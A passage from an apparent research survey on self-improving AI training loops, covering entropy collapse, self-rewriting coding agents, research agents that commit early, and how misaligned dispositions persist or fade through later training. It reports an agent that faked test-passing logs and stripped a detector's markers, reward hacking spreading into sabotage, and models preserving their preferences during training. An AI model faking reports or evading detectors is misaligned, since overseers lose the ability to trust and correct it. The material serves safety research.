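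Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, report that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever nobody acted to preserve it, and that performance then levelled off. They fitted the relation

$$R = -a e^H + b$$

where $R$ is the model's score on test problems and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The score rises as entropy falls, but entropy can't go below zero, so the score can't exceed $b - a$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, for instance, a model scores about 25% at an entropy of 0.6 and 40% at 0.3, and it can never get past 50%. In this account, training trades variety for performance until the variety runs out, much as March's simulated organization stops learning once its members agree.

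Cui and colleagues also derived why entropy falls. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the result as

$$\Delta H \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}\left[\log \pi(a|s),\, A(s,a)\right]$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choice $a$ in situation $s$, $A(s,a)$ is how much better than average that choice scores, and a larger $\beta$ means smaller updates. Entropy falls when the choices that are already likely also score well, and rises when unlikely choices score better. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. A model therefore narrows because it is mostly right about which of its present options are best, which is also how a sensible organization gets into a competency trap.

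*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a search agent, describes a typical case in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring. The effective number of options per text fragment fell only from 1.21 to 1.07. Most fragments have one sensible continuation, so a small drop in the average can reflect a large drop at the few points where the model picks a direction.

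But low entropy doesn't prove that a model has learned anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that models' entropy fell steadily even when their rewards were random. The paper attributes much of this to clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change a probability. A model can thus settle on arbitrary choices, as in the superstitious learning that Levitt and March describe. In other runs, entropy rose while results on held-out problems improved, so better performance doesn't always require less variety.

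### New solutions, or the old ones more often?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions or only makes a model produce its old ones more reliably. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights beat its trained version by about nine percentage points. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

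A made-up case with two problems shows how training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts. The original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving B.

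Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 hard problems and found at least one valid solution from the original model for 24 of them. The trained model did about as well on its own set of 25. On a harder test, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

They also made the trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the original model's. This helped slightly, but the original model still solved more problems, so lost entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Newcomers play a similar role in March's simulation.

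Longer and more varied training gave a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. They penalized departures from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy with the current version. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. It gained most on tasks where the starting model was weak, but on some maths tests the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank.

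*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities, provided that the training follows a curriculum. A curriculum could work by making correct answers frequent enough to reward. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, a loop that samples eight answers will almost never have a correct one to reward. Practice on easier problems might raise the rate to one in 100, and then about 8% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer that training can reinforce.

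These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models trained on one kind of task, and they left open whether models would eventually surpass the original with more training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the diversity of the training data as one of three factors that affect how entropy changes. The narrowing looks like a common result of training on a narrow set of problems without precautions, not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. Failed attempts, however many, cannot prove that a model is incapable of a solution rather than very unlikely to produce it, but in either case the model gets no practice at that solution in a training loop.

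### Keeping alternatives in use

Several remedies change how far one update can shift the probabilities of the model's choices. If clipping limits each relative change to 20%, a choice with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% in one update, while a choice at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit so that rare choices can become more likely faster. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that this averts the collapse in entropy but not a later stall in performance. Too much entropy is also a problem, because the model's choices become so random that the reward can't be traced to particular choices.

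Cui and colleagues instead limit how much training updates the fragments with the highest covariance, since these drive most of the fall in entropy. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, software that runs such training, their methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. On two sets of hard competition problems, the larger model gained about 15%. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) improved results by adding an entropy term to the training signal. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proposes raising the probability of unlikely options and lowering that of overconfident ones before reinforcement learning begins.

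Another advantage AI developers have over firms is that they can cheaply run the same model hundreds of times from the same starting point. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared five independent attempts by search agents at each question in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The similarity of their queries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. Separate runs can therefore explore different directions even if each one commits early. But a person or program still has to identify the best result, and extra attempts do little to recover approaches that training has made extremely rare.

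A small amount of outside information may also be enough to keep a loop improving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of change from round to round fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round restored progress. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops fed only by their own outputs degrade, but that no practical system needs to run that way. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

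### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent rewrites its own software while the model's weights stay fixed. The system archives working versions, including those that score below the best one, and any of them can become the parent of the next version. Versions with high scores or few descendants are more likely to be chosen.

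Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. Some of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have missed this line of descent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, always modifying the most recent version, and it improved far less. The comparison shows the value of being able to go back as much as the value of variety, because without the archive one bad change could hold back every later version until the system repaired it.

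The archive still favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that good agents produce good descendants. Wenyi Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) and found that an agent's current score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become. Their system instead judges an agent by the combined share of tests that it and all its descendants pass.

For example, suppose agent X passes 50 of 100 tests and its three children pass 45, 47 and 48. Agent Y passes only 40, but its children pass 55, 57 and 60. X scores higher than Y, but the system is more likely to build on Y because Y and its children passed 53% of their tests, compared with 47.5% for X and its children. Wang and colleagues report that their method produced better agents in less computing time than earlier methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine.

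This is close to the distinction between potential and competence. A developer who always builds on the highest scorer is like the organization that keeps choosing routine A. The match isn't exact, because Y is a better starting point for further changes but doesn't get better with practice. The family score, like the potential of routine B, can be known only after trials, so the developer still has to spend effort on agents that look second best.

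### Research agents that settle early

The agents in these experiments optimize a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less clearly defined work. The agents investigated the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed what it wrote.

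Agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from writing during the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The rule made little difference. The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and it did not change course in the remaining days.

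The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had access to automated reviews that raised many of the same objections, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could also have started a fresh agent with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

This behaviour resembles the hot stove effect more than the competency trap. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small tests that were too weak to justify doing so, which left them with their least interesting ones. They also had little opportunity to become skilled at an inferior method, because they ran for only six days with fixed weights. The co-authors disagree about the cause, and their proposed explanations include a lack of creativity, short-sightedness and "epistemic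 lock-in".

In a repeat of one task, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol also produced a poor paper, but it used most of its budget moving between hypotheses and had too little left to properly test the one it chose. The study had only five runs, including the pilots, which is too few to show how common either pattern is. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and newer models have since appeared.

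Larger studies suggest that how much early commitment contributes to failure depends on the task. In *Explore Before Committing*, a wrong initial direction accounted for about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp but only about 6% on GAIA, another test for AI assistants, where more of the errors came when agents put the evidence together. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses failures on 100 research tasks, lists "Frame-Lock & Tunnel Vision" as a recurring pattern. In its example, an agent read the paper that contained the successful method, considered a similar data-based approach, dismissed it for lack of a ready-made dataset, and used a physics-based model instead.

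### Stored skills and records of failure

Many agents now keep written instructions, called skills, for tasks they have met before. These skills can carry a habit from one task to the next even if the model's weights never change. Bakal led the introduction of 87 skills at Yahoo, covering work such as deploying services and meeting security rules. In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) warns that a library of proven procedures may lead to the competency traps that March described in organizations.

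Engineers at Yahoo who used the skills reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal expects agents to keep exploring because they fall back on general reasoning when no skill fits, have more freedom in low-risk work, and can benefit from new skills that engineers contribute. The risk should therefore be greatest where the library covers nearly everything, but Bakal didn't test this. Users can report a skill that is missing, incomplete or triggered at the wrong time, but they would have no reason to report one that works tolerably while a better method goes untried.

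*Phronix* (2026) describes an agent whose design clearly shows the same risk. Before its first attempt at a task, the agent counts the stored items that match. If it finds fewer than two, it does new research. Otherwise, it looks up what it has. This saves effort, but the agent skips new research even if the stored methods are mediocre.

Records of failure have similar effects. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares agents given a record of earlier attempts at a problem with agents given only the finished paper. On one programming task, the agent with the record got its first score after 11 minutes, and the agent without it did so after 37. On another task, the agent without a record tried a dead end after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later because it had forgotten the first failure. But on the programming task, the agent with the record also stuck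 to the design recommended in it. The paper suggests hiding parts of the record from agents capable of finding something better. A record could also preserve the hot stove effect if a good idea failed once through bad luck and every later agent reads that it doesn't work.

Stored experience can help or hurt. *S³Gym* (2026) tested models on seven text-based games after letting them practise and keep what they had learned. Summaries of past play helped when a game had general rules to discover, but often did worse than the raw history when success depended on exact details. Training on the experience brought large gains in some games and severe losses in others. An agent that relies on old lessons can therefore do worse than one that has none, and Barnett and Hansen inferred the same about Illinois banks.

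### Frame lock-in, and what narrowing leaves open

Developers can detect many of these problems from inside the loop by measuring entropy or counting the different approaches an agent tries. These measures would miss what Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, in which a loop keeps working towards an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. This can happen even when the loop is stable and its answers are honest, varied and checked against reality. Only someone who judges the objective by other criteria can notice it, as with the arms manufacturer's dependence on military sales. Chen and colleagues concede that the evidence for frame lock-in is scattered, and most of their examples come from studies of other topics.

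If an agent narrows its methods, that is also weak evidence that it has misaligned dispositions, because either can occur without the other. Kirgis and colleagues studied agents that settled on weak approaches, but found no significant cheating. When experiments failed to support an attractive claim, the agents dropped it and reported the negative result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the reverse. Its archive kept many lines of development open, and one of the agents it produced wrote fake logs showing that it had run its tests and passed. When Zhang and colleagues began scoring agents on whether they had stopped faking logs, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. Wider exploration had led to a better way to raise the score, as it would for the coding model whose false reports earn points. Policy entropy would not have revealed the faking either,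 since it can be equally low in a model that always runs its tests and one that always fakes the results.

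## Do dispositions set early in training survive later training?

Each stage of a language model's training starts from the weights the previous stage produced. A disposition can therefore form long before reinforcement learning narrows the model's choices, but later training can weaken or remove it. Some dispositions have lasted through millions of later examples, while others have largely disappeared after fewer than two hundred.

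### What a model learns about AI from its training text

Pretraining text includes science fiction about evil computers and research papers on how AI might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion fragments of text. One version got ordinary web text, and another got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

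The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
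|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through the same post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, which included 2.15 million example conversations. Afterward, on the covered questions, the version trained on well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary version 34%. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, so about two thirds of it lasted. The comparison is rough, because the later test added an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

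The version trained on examples of badly behaved AIs was six points worse than the ordinary one at first, but better after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target that behaviour. Some other versions, which saw the bad examples late, did show a lasting increase in misalignment. The main comparison is therefore better evidence that a good early disposition can last than that a bad one can.

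Their post-training also did little to challenge either disposition. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. In the test, the models only had to pick between two written options.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a similar experiment on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on 230,000 of the same documents, then put them through reinforcement learning on maths and code, without safety training. On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did about as well as the copy trained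 on documents about good ones. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The effect that survived was mostly limited to situations like those in the documents, so it was much narrower than a general disposition.

### Alike now, different after the next update

Two models that behave alike can respond very differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion weights and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then fine-tuned all six identically to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one percentage point of each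 other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability.

In the next stage, Lu and colleagues again trained both copies identically, using pairs of answers to make the more helpful answer in each pair more likely. The web copy's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32 points, and the safety copy's by 24. The difference was larger when they instead used reinforcement learning to teach the copies to find greatest common divisors. The reward had nothing to do with refusing, and both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety copy's by only 6.

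Ordinary tests miss such differences because they measure what a model does with its present weights, and many settings of the weights produce the same answers. As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses a request when two internal signals add up to more than 2. The signals are 3 and 0 in one copy and 1 and 2 in the other, so both copies refuse. If further training halves the first signal in each copy, the totals become 1.5 and 2.5, and only the second copy still refuses. Two models could therefore have the same share of bad behaviour now ($p_0$) and very different shares after more training ($p_n$), though Lu and colleagues don't establish what differs inside their copies. A developer would have to train both models further and compare the results to find out which disposition is more entrenched.

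Targeted prompts can also reveal differences that remain after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained on differently arranged text. After fine-tuning, all of them wrote well-aligned answers, but prompts designed to draw out misaligned answers revealed a higher probability of misalignment in one group.

Lu and colleagues also trained two copies of a model on the same safety text and web text, changing only the order, so that one copy got the safety text last and the other got it first. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 21 points in the next stage of training for the copy with safety text last, and by 36 points for the other. Each stage of training changes the weights that hold the effects of earlier stages, so the effects of the most recent text have had the least chance of being overwritten when a new stage begins.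 Founders' choices can persist in a firm because the people who joined for those choices are still there, but early training text has no equivalent group to preserve its effects.

Tice and colleagues' results also suggest that late training has more influence than early training. When they added documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1% of pretraining, the final misalignment rate was 15.2%. When they added about ten times as many throughout pretraining, the rate was only slightly lower, at 13.2%.

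Safety text that comes last in training still has little effect if it is a tiny part of the whole. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9 points when it amounted to 1% of the training before it. The benefit fell to about 3 points at 0.1%, and almost to zero at 0.01%. The copy trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were, so the training had preserved a habit of refusing more than good judgement about what to refuse.

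### The pull of pretraining

If pretraining is so much larger than any later stage, we might expect its effects to persist through later training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further, and calls this tendency elasticity.

Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A fragment to which the model gives probability $p$ can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. A model of limited size can't fit all its training data perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset well. Ji and colleagues derive that when a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

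$$\Delta_i \propto \frac{1}{|D_i|}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's fit to it. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the disturbance changes the fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Similarly, when someone pulls on two springs joined end to end, the weaker one stretches more.

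To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which is consistent with the models approaching their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

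The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference to its result. But Lu and colleagues changed only the order and found a large difference, so the size of pretraining can be only part of the explanation. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, and they haven't tested elasticity over the whole course of training.

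Elasticity should weaken bad dispositions as well as good ones if they come from a short, late stage. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on misaligned answers and then on harmless ones, and a few steps of the second training removed most of the misalignment. They also explain why some dispositions revert faster than others. In the simplest version of their theory, which ignores any carry-over between situations, the pull on a model's alignment is

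$$F = -s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2$$

where $s$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. The $a_i$ are the probabilities of the possible next fragments in aligned answers, and the $b_i$ are those in misaligned ones. The sums of squares measure how narrow the answers are. Suppose that $s$ is 0.9 and the misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten openings. If every aligned answer begins the same way, $F$ is −0.89, a strong pull away from alignment. If the aligned answers are also spread over ten openings, it is only −0.08. A model that gives 90% misaligned answers, all with the same opening, feels an equally strong pull in the other direction.

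The pull acts only during training, and the new training data can add to it or cancel it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that the examples most likely to trigger a return are those that differ most from the answers the aligned model would have given. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on narrow safety data lost their safety faster, as the formula predicts, but the researchers couldn't measure the forces directly.

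A disposition can also affect later training after it seems to have gone. Huang and colleagues trained models towards some behaviour, trained them back until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This happened with safe answers, positive film reviews and misalignment. A model can therefore seem to have lost its misalignment and still be unusually easy to misalign again.

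### How a learned exploit spread

A disposition can also come from reinforcement learning and spread well beyond what the training rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. They first trained the model on documents that described ways to exploit the tests in coding tasks, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's actual training.

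The model learned the exploits and became misaligned in other ways too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes the misalignment as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests, and says it included sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. When a narrow bad habit spreads like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment. One explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with bad characters, so reinforcing the cheating also reinforces the character's other traits.

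Later safety training removed only part of the problem. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report that the fix held only in situations resembling chat. Safety training on more varied situations did work, according to Yudelson and Ivanov. Telling the model during training that the exploit was permitted also prevented the broader misalignment, although the model still exploited the tests.

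This method is called inoculation prompting, and two research groups introduced it in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. In an experiment from one of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), training favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training instructions asked for brevity, the finished model was almost as playful as it would have been without them, but hardly briefer than before training. The instruction already produced the brevity, so training changed the model's normal behaviour less. With reward hacking, giving the model permission may also weaken the association with a bad character, since following the rules of an exercise isn't cheating.

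Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misalignment and the remedy in an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so it could pass only by exploiting them. Models that learned to do this without permission became more misaligned on several other evaluations, while models given permission to exploit the tests scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

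They then tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were supposed to break. A model can therefore appear to hold an early belief, and even defend it, without that belief controlling what later training does.

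Not every model generalizes from cheating in this way. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks, without any documents about the exploits. The models also cheated on new tasks but showed almost no wider misalignment, even when the instructions forbade the cheating that training rewarded. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a single trait, and that documents about reward hacking might encourage a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait. They don't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have changed the result. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced Anthropic's study and found wider misalignment only inconsistently. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

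### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A remedy that works on ordinary tests may still leave the disposition in place in particular situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of a set of general questions. When the instructions also asked for the answer in the form of Python code, the rate was 22%.

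Training on the good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After a model had learned from insecure code alone, training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero on ordinary questions and to 0.4% with the coding instruction. Mixing may let a model learn from the start that each kind of example belongs to a different situation.

Inoculation prompting can have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), made an inoculated model misaligned again by telling it that it was evil, and to some degree just by telling it that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that the effect was smaller but didn't disappear when the model had learned from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried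 to confine bad behaviour to situations marked by an invented word. Broad misalignment without the word fell from 41% to 17%, but instructions similar to those used in training raised it again, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well.

A model that helps build its successor will often encounter coding cues. If its misalignment appears mainly around code, it could behave well in conversation but badly in the work that shapes the next model. A measurement of $p_n$ therefore has to include situations like those in which the disposition formed.

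### Persistence or fragility

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a lasting disposition can suddenly become fragile. They trained a model with about 100 billion weights on 190 million text fragments about a fictional shipping company, whose AI dispatchers choose crews by following a charter, even when this costs more. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

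In another run, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Only the 164 examples distinguished between the two motives. The other 8,028 fitted both equally well, so they gave the model no training signal against the charter. The most important factor is probably whether later training contains examples that distinguish between dispositions, since a much larger number that fit either one can leave the earlier disposition unchanged. This would also help explain why the effects Tice and colleagues found lasted through so much post-training, which seldom dealt with the kinds of choices in their test.

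Training that has nothing to do with a disposition can still erode it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of that compassion, compared with 40% for training on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Arithmetic training likewise reduced refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Whether a disposition lasts when later training neither rewards nor penalizes it may therefore depend on how recently the model acquired it, how much training produced it and how varied that training was.

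Some models have also acted so as to preserve their existing preferences during training, a cause of persistence that organizational routines lack.

The fragility of good dispositions is a problem for safety, but it also suggests that developers could remove many bad ones with little training. If a coding model falsely reports that its tests have passed, a few hundred examples of honest reports might be enough to correct it, provided that they cover the situations in which it makes the false ones. The developers would have to know about the false reports to write those examples. When a model is trained repeatedly on its own answers, any false reports that the filter misses will become training examples that reinforce the behavior.

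## Does repeated self-training entrench dispositions or wear them away?

The competency trap suggests that a self-improvement loop will lock in an early bad disposition, because a disposition that scores well gets more practice. *Corrigibility*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, suggests the opposite. It argues that a system with roughly good motives would help correct its remaining faults.

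Suppose an AI system wants almost what its overseers want. They want to find and fix its faults, so it has a reason to report them and to build a successor with fewer. Christiano described this as a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever someone drops it. Developers would only have to get the first system into the basin, and later versions would move closer to what the overseers want.

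The argument holds only if the system recognizes its faults as faults. A model that thinks its overseers prefer good news would consider false test reports helpful, and it might teach its successor to write more convincing ones.

Most self-training loops involve no such wish to improve and simply train on whatever outputs a rule selects. Even so, a simple rule can create a basin. Suppose a model answers each question three times, trains on whichever behaviour is in the majority, and then reproduces the mix it was trained on. If $p_n$ is the share of bad answers after $n$ rounds, then

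$$p_{n+1} = 3p_n^2 - 2p_n^3$$

The same self-training rule can remove a fault or entrench it, depending on how common the fault is at the start. A model that starts with 40% bad answers has fewer than 3% after five rounds, while one that starts with 60% has more than 97%.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers to related questions, or to the same question asked several times. It needs few or no human-written answers, which makes it attractive for self-improvement. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

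Africa and Mani first fine-tuned each model to have one of four faults. Some models learned to reward hack, and some became broadly misaligned after learning to give risky financial advice. Others learned sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The rest learned a false rule that restaurant reviews mentioning "ambiance" are positive. They then applied one round of consistency training to the models. In one method, the model answers three times and trains on the answer it assigns the highest probability. In another, it trains on its own revised drafts.

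| Fault | Average rate before consistency training | Share of runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% |
| False clue | 40% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% |

A majority rule would have made both reward hacking and sycophancy more common, since both started above 75%. But reward hacking mostly fell, so a fault's initial frequency doesn't explain the results. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training preserves behaviour that stays the same when the question or the sampling changes. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied a great deal. As evidence, Africa and Mani report that the answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison between models is only an indirect measure of how stable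 a fault is within one model.

The pattern also changed with model size. In the models with 70 billion weights, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 percentage points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Larger models may cheat more uniformly, but the researchers ran each combination of model and method only once at this size.

The two methods that reduced reward hacking most, by about 55 and 49 points, train a model to treat a leading question like a neutral one. After this training, models scored only 28% and 26% on a knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Some of them may have stopped cheating because they had lost most of their general ability.

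### When picking the best answer makes a fault more common

Many self-training loops sample several answers and train on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low. Of the high-scoring answers, 60% are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, so the overall rate is 40%. If the loop picks the best of three answers, it gets a high-scoring one 87.5% of the time, and the rate among the selected answers is

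$$0.875 \times 60\% + 0.125 \times 20\% = 55\%$$

If the two percentages were reversed, selection would cut the rate from 40% to 25%. If they were equal, the rate would stay at 40%.

When the first case is repeated, the rate rises to almost 60% in the second round and then levels off. By then nearly every answer scores high, so the sycophantic ones can't be told apart from the rest by score. Under selection alone, the rate can therefore settle well below 100%.

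In the experiments, the score and the fault were usually only weakly related. In one large model, the rate of reward hacking varied only between 47% and 56% from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest. Choosing among more candidates didn't reliably help, and a single answer with no selection often worked about as well. Something other than selection must have caused most of the change.

Africa and Mani attribute it mainly to training on self-generated answers, regardless of which answers the loop selects. As a control, they trained models on the most likely answer to each question. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods. Sycophancy hardly changed on average, but it rose by about 8 points when models trained on their own revisions. Selection or revision therefore seems to drive the rise in sycophancy, but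 the evidence is weaker because only one method showed a statistically significant difference from the control on sycophancy.

Even when a separate reward model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs. Earlier training made more difference. In a model with 8 billion weights, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points when applied before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, but left it almost unchanged when applied afterwards. Africa and Mani also point out that earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with two of the same methods, using models whose answers to neutral questions were mostly sound. This is some support for the basin idea, since a model that mostly behaves well has good behaviour to be consistent with. But one round of training shows only the direction of the first step, not where a loop would end up.

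### Losing a good disposition

Repeated self-training can also destroy a disposition that looks secure. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly applied self-distillation to models that initially refused every one of 20 harmful requests. Self-distillation trains a model to answer as if it had been given some extra text, even when that text is absent. A developer might use it to make a model follow an instruction without having to repeat the instruction each time. In the experiment, each updated model produced the training answers for the next update.

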